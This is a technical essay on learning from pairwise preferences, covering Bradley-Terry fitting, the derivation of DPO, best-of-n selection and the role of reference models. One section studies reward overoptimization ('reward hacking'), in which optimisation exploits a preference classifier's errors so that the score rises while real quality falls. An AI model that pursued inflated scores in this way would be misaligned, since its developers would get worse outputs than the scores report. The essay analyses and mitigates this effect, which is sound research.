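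To choose their 512 pairs, the researchers ranked the photographs by PickScore, a preference classifier trained on choices between images for the same prompt. The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so the loss does not justify comparing them across prompts. The good results suggest that such comparisons can still be useful in practice.

### When one score per output can fit the choices

So far the argument has assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead. They treat each record as a draw from a distribution $P(x, y^+, y^-)$ over prompts, winners and losers. From this they define the *conditional preference distribution*, which is the probability that output $y_1$ beats output $y_2$ given that the two meet:

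$$\omega(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P(x,y_1,y_2)}{P(x,y_1,y_2) + P(x,y_2,y_1)}$$

If the polite answer beats the curt one in 70 records and loses to it in 30, the estimate of $\omega$ is 0.7. This definition requires no hidden utility or logistic curve, but it gives no value for two outputs that were never compared.

Pukdee and colleagues then give the exact condition under which scores can reproduce $\omega$. There must be a positive number $h(x,y)$ for each output such that, for every pair that people compare,

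$$\frac{P(x,y_1,y_2)}{P(x,y_2,y_1)} = \frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the condition holds, the score is $\log h(x,y)$. If it fails, no scoring network, however large, can match all the probabilities.

The condition requires odds to multiply along a chain. Zhang and Ranganath give an example where people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Those odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the odds of A beating C must be 3.5, or a probability of 77.8%. If people prefer A to C only 65% of the time, the model is wrong even though the order A, B, C is consistent.

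Xing states the same condition in terms of log odds, which must add up to zero around any closed loop of comparisons. When they do, and a chain of comparisons connects all the outputs for a prompt, the scores are unique up to one constant. If people compare only A with B and C with D, each pair has its own constant, so the data don't determine whether A is better than C.

Most preference datasets have just one pair per prompt, so the comparisons form no loops, and a free score for each output could fit any probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%. The data therefore can't test the assumption directly. A network that shares its weights across prompts, however, still has to compromise between similar pairs.

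Violations do appear where people have compared the same contestants many times. Xing found cyclic patterns in the votes of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two chatbots, that were too large to be sampling noise. These votes rank whole chatbots, and different pairs of chatbots may have been compared on different questions, so they are weaker evidence about cycles among answers to one prompt.

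### The score as a ratio of densities

The scores have a particularly simple meaning when winners and losers come from separate sources. Suppose that, for each prompt, a developer draws the winner from a distribution $p_+$ and independently draws the loser from another distribution $p_-$. The probability of a record is then a product, and the odds become

$$\frac{P(x,y_1,y_2)}{P(x,y_2,y_1)} = \frac{p_+(y_1 \mid x)}{p_-(y_1 \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{p_+(y_2 \mid x)}{p_-(y_2 \mid x)}$$

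This has exactly the required form, with $h = p_+/p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that such data always fit the Bradley-Terry model, and that the score, up to the usual constant, is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

With three possible answers to the late-assignment question, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Share of winners | Share of losers | Ratio | Score |
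|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Curt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The polite answer beats the curt one in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the records and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so it wins 94% of their comparisons. The sigmoid of their score difference (2.71) is also 94%. An answer's score depends on the ratio of its share of winners to its share of losers, not on how common the answer is. An answer that made up 3% of winners and 1% of losers would score 1.10, the same as the polite answer.

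In synthetic datasets, the winners often come from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one. The ideal score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to produce an answer than the weak one. If the strong model starts most answers with a summary and the weak one never does, a summary earns a high score even if people don't prefer it. The classifier learns to tell the two models apart, so it predicts preferences only to the extent that an answer's source does.

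Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether winners and losers are independent to judge whether the Bradley-Terry model suits a dataset. They warn, for example, about winners made by editing the loser. But failing this check doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Suppose a person compares two random answers from the same generator and chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. An answer that loses to an excellent opponent is, on average, better than one that loses to a poor opponent, so winners and losers are not independent even though the model fits perfectly. The theorem requires only that some independent dataset, not necessarily the one at hand, would have the same choice probabilities.

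Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, offer a related reading. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over outputs and chooses A over B with probability

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A) + p^*(B)}$$

If so, the loss is lowest when $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to the annotator's distribution $p^*(y)$, that is, when each score $r(y)$ equals $\log p^*(y)$ plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, a small network closely recovered a two-peaked distribution. The two readings agree if the losers are spread evenly over all outputs, because dividing by a flat density changes only the constant.

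For text, this distribution may not describe what people want to read. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so the rule can favour a text just because it is short. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator whose implicit distribution was a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the rule above, this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. Adjusting each probability for length reduced this to 5%.

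### What training finds when the model is wrong

The loss has a minimum even when no set of scores fits. Write $\omega_{12}$ for the true probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $m_{12}$ for the margin by which the score of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_2$. Pukdee and colleagues show that, leaving out pairs of identical outputs, the expected loss is

$$L(r) = C + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_{12}\,\|\,\sigma(m_{12})\big)\right]$$

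The constant $C$ reflects how unpredictable people's choices are, and no scores can reduce it. The second term is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of a choice, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compare them. Training is therefore meant to find the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choices by this measure, which statisticians call a *KL projection*. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the divergence can fall to zero, and the predicted probabilities then match the true ones.

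Relative scores fail most clearly when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and compare the three pairs equally often. Score differences around the loop must add up to zero, but the log odds add up to 2.54, so no scores fit exactly. At the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Each output wins 70% of its comparisons with one opponent and 30% with the other, or half overall. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which gives the same number of wins, and because the loss is convex in the scores, they are the best possible fit.

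| | People's choices | Equal scores | Scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 16% |
| Average loss | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.859 |

The last column ranks A above B above C. It predicts two pairs exactly, and following its ranking would match 57% of individual choices instead of 50%, but its confident mistake on the third pair adds more to the loss than the two exact predictions remove. The classifier therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that people have no preference among the three outputs, though they have a clear preference in every comparison. A classifier that reads both outputs together can represent such a cycle because it doesn't have to give each output a single score.

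Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If a third of people rank the outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If their preferences stay the same but 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other two pairs, equal scores are no longer the best fit. The classifier ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats B 66% of the time and beats C 58% of the time, even though 70% of people still prefer C to A.

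Xing shows that a ranking can be wrong even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In one example, output A is best, B is second and C is third, and most people choose the better output in every pair. This is the case, for instance, if people choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the classifier ranks outputs by their average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. It therefore puts B first and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time.

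Xing's explanation is that some differences are easier to notice than others. The fault in C might be obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. An even split can therefore mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few annotators caught. Annotators' choices alone can't distinguish these cases, and Xing proves that more labels of the same kind don't help. Choices driven by a consistent bias, such as a liking for a familiar format, can even satisfy the Bradley-Terry condition exactly, so a good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure the quality people would recognise after careful thought.

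### Mixing annotators who want different things

The disagreement between annotators described earlier can cause problems across several outputs, even though the best margin for a single pair matches the split. This is because a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't generally follow it. In an example from Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and the dataset doesn't record which.

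One annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee. A model trained as though there were only one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted, because each annotator chose it over the other's favourite. A single annotator who liked both iced and hot coffee would have made different choices, and the training would have worked.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with language models. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and one who liked long sentences, and tuned a generator on 32,768 comparisons from the two. It produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. With a single simulated annotator who liked both lengths, the generator learned to write short and long sentences. These experiments trained the generator directly instead of a separate classifier, but the same assumption failed. In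 the coffee example, the researchers separated the two annotators without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed with the language models.

### How margin and connectivity affect learning

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is right, a classifier trained on a finite dataset can order many pairs wrongly. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that affect this. The first is the size of the true margins. A pair's order is still correct if the error in its estimated margin is smaller than the true margin, so large margins tolerate more error. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare outputs of similar quality, because that advice is for measuring the size of a gap rather than getting the order right.

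The second property is *connectivity*, which describes how well agreement on the training comparisons guarantees agreement on the outputs that matter later. For two possible scoring functions $f$ and $g$, write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the margins they give to a pair. The connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

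The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about test outputs, using the variance within each prompt so that a constant shift makes no difference. Low connectivity means that two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still rank the test outputs very differently. Connectivity is zero in the earlier case, where people compare only A with B and C with D and each output has its own free score, because raising the scores of C and D by the same amount, however large, doesn't change the training loss.

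The two properties combine in a lower bound on accuracy. For any gap $k$ greater than zero,

$$\text{accuracy} \geq \Pr(|\Delta r^*| \geq k) - \frac{D\,K}{k^2 \lambda}$$

Here $\Delta r^*$ is the true margin, $D$ is a constant, and $K$ grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with more data. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least $k$. The second is an upper limit on how often the estimated margin could be wrong by $k$ or more, and it grows as connectivity falls. The bound describes the worst case, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting a particular classifier's accuracy.

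To test these ideas, the researchers created 16 artificial items that served as both prompts and outputs. A fixed network supplied the true scores, and a second network with the same design learned from simulated comparisons. Spreading the scores out evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, mostly when data were scarce.

They then varied the quality of the losers. Under their design the winners changed too, so very weak or very strong losers confined nearly all comparisons to a few outputs. Estimated connectivity was about 3.3 with evenly drawn losers, 0.03 with extremely weak ones and 0.006 with extremely strong ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

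*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same ideas to a common kind of dataset, in which a developer generates several answers and uses the best one as the winner. The paper argues that the value of such a dataset depends on which comparisons it makes available, as well as on the quality of its winners. Generating more answers gives a better winner, which is usually assumed to improve the training data, but a classifier trained only on comparisons with outstanding winners may learn little about how to order ordinary answers.

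Another experiment checked what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. Pukdee and colleagues added preference cycles to their simulated choices, in a way that kept the best-fitting scores the same. They then compared the average error in the predicted probabilities with and without the cycles:

| Training comparisons | Error when the model holds | Error with added cycles |
|---|---|---|
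| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

In both cases the learned scores moved towards the same target. With cycles, the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average at the largest size, because no set of scores can represent cyclic preferences. More data would reduce the part of this error due to imperfect estimates, but not the part caused by the cycles. The researchers chose the strength of the cycles, so the result confirms the theory but does not show how large the error is for human choices.

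In their last experiment, they trained a linear scoring layer on each of four real datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each and fixed embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic-HH dataset mentioned earlier, PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety, SHP uses Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four classifiers on the same pairs from UltraFeedback.

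| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues explain the differences by combining margin size and connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large margins but low connectivity, presumably because safety comparisons reveal little about the general questions in the test. SHP has the smallest margins but does better than both because of its high connectivity. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but much larger margins, and it does best.

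The explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to test it properly. HH-RLHF does better than PKU-SafeRLHF on both properties and still has slightly lower accuracy, though the difference could be noise. UltraFeedback also has the simpler advantage that its training and test pairs come from the same source. The margins in the table are the classifiers' estimates, while the theory is about the true margins. Under the loss used, a margin of 10 means a predicted probability above 99.99%, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 74%.

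The accuracy figures don't measure agreement with people either. The researchers relabelled the test pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the preference classifier described earlier. An accuracy of 82.2% means that the new classifier agreed with Skywork on 82.2% of pairs, whether or not people would make the same choices. Both classifiers build on Llama 3.1 8B models, so they may share some mistakes.

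## Where the reference model enters the loss and how a separate classifier removes it

DPO and a separately trained preference classifier learn from the same preference pairs and use the same Bradley-Terry model, but they get their scores from different sources, so only DPO needs a reference model in its loss.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal that earlier methods pursued with reinforcement learning. The generator should earn high scores without moving far from the reference model:

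$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Since the KL divergence averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the generator's own outputs, both terms fit into one average:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

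The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible generator is $\pi^*$. This *tilted distribution* multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with the output's score.

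DPO uses this formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. With the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, an output's score, without the cancelled term, is

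$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The constant that makes a classifier's zero point arbitrary is thus what makes DPO possible.

The loss has the same form as a classifier's, but the score $r_\theta$ is an implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an output. Computing it therefore requires the output's probability before training, which the reference model provides. At the first step the generator and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability for every pair is 50%. Dividing by the reference model's probability also largely corrects for the low probabilities the generator gives long answers, since the reference model gives them low probabilities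 too.

### Giving the score its own network

Suppose that the generator stays frozen and a separate network supplies the score, $r_\phi$. The distribution to aim for is the base model $\pi_0$ tilted by that score:

$$\pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the base model also serves as the reference model, the implicit reward of this distribution is

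$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)\, \pi_0(y \mid x)} = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log Z_\phi(x)$$

The base model's probability appears in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Subtracting the rewards of two outputs removes $Z_\phi(x)$ as well, and the DPO loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

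This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A preference classifier trained in the usual way therefore has the same target as DPO but doesn't need a reference model. Wang and colleagues apply the same cancellation to the separate steps of an image generator. The loss also no longer contains the penalty strength $\beta$, so developers can choose it after training the classifier. With DPO, they must choose $\beta$ before training and retrain for each new value.

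### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\beta = 1$. The table compares the tilted distribution with the result of fitting the same preferences using the generator's log-likelihood, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, as the score, without the reference model.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | Base probability × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Tilted distribution | Bare likelihood |
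|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.571 |

The fourth column adds to 1.9, and dividing each entry by 1.9 gives the tilted distribution. With the bare likelihood, the probabilities themselves must be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4 whatever the base probabilities are, so they are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

Both methods fit the preferences perfectly, predicting that people prefer C to A 80% of the time, and B to A and C to B 67% of the time. DPO calculates these figures from the changes in probability. C is now 2.105 times as likely as before and A is 0.526 times as likely, a ratio of 4. The two losses are equal, but the generators differ, and the second produces C much more often. Moving the score into a separate classifier keeps the target the same, unlike removing the reference model from a likelihood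 score. Adding 5 to all the classifier's scores would also leave the target unchanged, because every entry in the fourth column would grow by the same factor.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) show in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the bare-likelihood loss corresponds to maximising the score plus $\beta$ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly a generator spreads its probability. The result is a tilted distribution whose base gives every output the same probability. Such a base is harmless when the only possible outputs are three sensible answers, but with text it would make a random string of tokens as likely as a sentence. Training starts from a competent model and usually stops long before it could reach this target, but methods that drop the reference, such as SimPO, ORPO and CPO, still add other constraints.

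### What the equivalence assumes

To match DPO's target distribution, the classifier has to steer the same model that DPO would have used as its reference. If DPO uses a stronger model than the original base model as its reference, its target is a reweighted version of that stronger model, and a classifier attached to the base model would produce a different distribution.

The preference pairs also have to connect the possible outputs. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying the generator's probabilities for both outputs in a pair by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If people compare only A with B, DPO can move probability from both to C, which nobody has judged. Those comparisons also don't determine how a classifier scores C relative to A and B. But the classifier and the DPO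 network generalise in different ways, so they may treat C differently and lead to different generators even when their losses on the pairs are equal.

Unanimous labels cause a further problem because they push margins up without limit. If A always beats B, the ideal DPO generator never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect on the final ratio between the two outputs.

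Even with good data, the equivalence is guaranteed only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the ideal solutions and training finds them. Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss is computed on stored pairs rather than the generator's current outputs. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, fully flexible versions of both methods reach the same closest fit, provided that they use the same pairs.

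The last requirement is a way to sample from the tilted distribution. DPO provides one because it trains its generator to match that distribution. A classifier only scores outputs, so the base model still has to generate them.

### How the base model returns at the time of use

A language model can't easily sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, because the probability of the next token would depend on the scores of every possible continuation (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Developers use approximations instead.

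The simplest method is *best-of-n* selection. The base model writes $n$ answers, the classifier scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. In the three-output example, best-of-2 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. Increasing $n$ has only roughly the same effect as increasing $1/\beta$, because best-of-n uses the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. The KL divergence from the base model is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 samples to 5.9 for 1,000.

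*Soft best-of-n* also uses the gaps. It chooses among the $n$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and $\lambda = 0$ makes all candidates equally likely. With many candidates and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, it approximates the tilted distribution.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights instead. For each output that the generator writes, the usual reward is

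$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This brings back a reference model in the loss that trains the generator, so the whole process uses one even though the classifier's training does not.

For image generators there is also guidance, where the classifier's gradient nudges each denoising step of a frozen base model.

All these methods limit the output to what the base model can produce. If the base model writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, that answer will almost never be among 16 candidates, however highly the classifier would score it.

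### Exploiting the classifier's errors

The tie to the base model also protects against errors in the scores. A generator or selection procedure that optimizes strongly for high scores will find outputs that the classifier overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with a classifier that looks useful. The base model writes two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the classifier gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly and slightly overrates the rare one. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives the following results:

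| Candidates | Share of the rare bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

In the tilted distribution, a penalty for moving away from the base model with $\beta = 0.05$ holds the bad answer's share to 5% and gives an average quality of 0.857, better than any row in the table. With a penalty ten times weaker, the share rises to 69% and quality falls to 0.555.

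The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a preference classifier with 6 billion parameters played the role of the public. Its scores defined true quality, and it labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller classifiers on those pairs, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against them. True quality first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants that differ between the methods, the curves followed

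$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger classifiers and more comparisons both raised the quality that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the classifiers were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether an explicit KL penalty helps in reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced how far the generator drifted, but at any given distance the true quality was no better than without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early here, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

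Not every classifier error causes true quality to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a classifier that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so the error can't harm best-of-n. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the errors follow independent bell curves, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. A decline requires errors that favour particular kinds of output. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point, so quality can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move in one direction throughout. This result is weaker than their description of the rise and fall as inevitable.

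Where the errors fall in the ranking also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reversed a classifier's ranking of only the best answers. The damage was hard to see at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. A classifier that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate divergence. Average benchmark accuracy can hide this difference, since strong optimisation depends mostly on comparisons between very good answers.

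More recent work connects the safe distance from the base model to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the spread of quality among possible outputs, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-n, doubling the preference data therefore justifies at most about twice as many candidates.

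They tested the data part of this law by training classifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter classifier instead of people. For each smaller classifier, they recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. In the main test, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A plain $\log M$ curve explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it sometimes fitted slightly better. The experiment is strong evidence that the returns from extra data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also used no human labels and didn't train a generator.

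Overoptimization remains a practical problem in 2026, including outside text. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that ordinary best-of-n improved and then worsened as the number of candidates grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high as the number of candidate actions grew. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning for image generators, human judgements of quality typically improve along with the classifier's score only for a short period.

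Keeping the model closer to the base model helps, but *GRPO-Guard* notes that a heavy KL penalty also slows real improvement, and *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that favouring typical answers excludes some unusual ones that are better. In the robot study, soft best-of-n with 75 candidates gave modest protection, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

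DPO can also overoptimize, even though its loss contains a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the win rates of generators trained with DPO and similar methods follow the same formula as Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve. A low $\beta$ still lets the generator move too far from the reference model.

### Do reference models cause harm?

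The most direct tests of Wang and colleagues' complaint about bias and instability keep DPO's loss and vary the penalty's strength or the reference model. Liu and colleagues varied both, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to its own, after correcting for answer length.

| Penalty strength ($\beta$) | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
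| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate text |

At a penalty strength of 0.1, which earlier projects had used, the reference model limited the performance of both generators. When the penalty was too weak, performance fell quickly, and one of the generators stopped producing usable text. These results support the complaint about sensitivity to the penalty strength, but they also show that the reference model prevents a worse failure.

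In a separate comparison on Mistral 7B, the model trained with the bare-likelihood loss scored 12.84%, against 16.25% for DPO at its best setting, and its answers were about twice as long as DPO's. Despite writing worse answers, it ranked existing ones more accurately, giving the preferred answer the higher probability in 69.7% of test pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO.

The choice of reference model mattered as much as the penalty. The next table gives the best score for each combination across several values of $\beta$:

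| Reference model | Training Mistral 7B | Training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the model in training | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37% | 11.17% |

Tulu 2 did worse with Mistral as its reference than it had before any preference training. Tulu 2 comes from the Llama family, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. Gains from a stronger reference also need careful interpretation, because DPO aims at a reweighted version of its reference and so partly trains the model to imitate it. The Mistral reference scored 20.55% by itself, almost the same as the model trained against it.

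A more specific complaint is that DPO's gradient shrinks too early on pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found that about 45% of pairs in a commonly used dataset were like this, even for a reference that had already had preference training. Suppose the reference favours the rejected answer by 3 units of log probability, and training has reduced the generator's preference for that answer to 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's margin is already 2 and its gradient factor has dropped to 0.119, although the generator is still more likely to write the rejected answer.

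Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the base model writes one answer nine times as often as another, and people prefer the rarer one 80% of the time, the tilted distribution still makes the common answer 2.25 times as likely as the rare one. DPO produces this result by design, because the KL-regularised objective gives weight to the base model's probabilities as well as to people's choices. That weight is harmful if the base model's probabilities are arbitrary, and useful if they contain information that the preference pairs lack, such as what fluent text looks like.

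Yuan and colleagues treat the reference as neutral on such pairs and keep DPO's loss on the others. In the example, this raises the gradient factor from 0.119 to 0.731. Their full method scored 41% higher than DPO on average in relative terms, but it also used a stronger reference and required a larger margin. Without these two additions, the gain in tests on Llama 3 fell from 8.9 to 4.7 percentage points. Ignoring the reference on these pairs therefore seems to help, although the method no longer targets the original tilted distribution. It may also amplify wrong labels, because the reference model's ranking is sometimes correct when the label is wrong.

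In the same study, a version of DPO that regularly updates its reference model scored 31.8% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 24.3% for ordinary DPO. This also suggests that an outdated reference model can make training less effective.

A reference model can also help to select training data. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) kept only pairs where the reference model gave the two answers clearly different probabilities per token, whichever it favoured. Training one model with DPO on about 30% of the pairs raised its score on a ten-point test from 7.40 to 7.80. Mistral 7B gained only 0.01 when trained on about half of the data.

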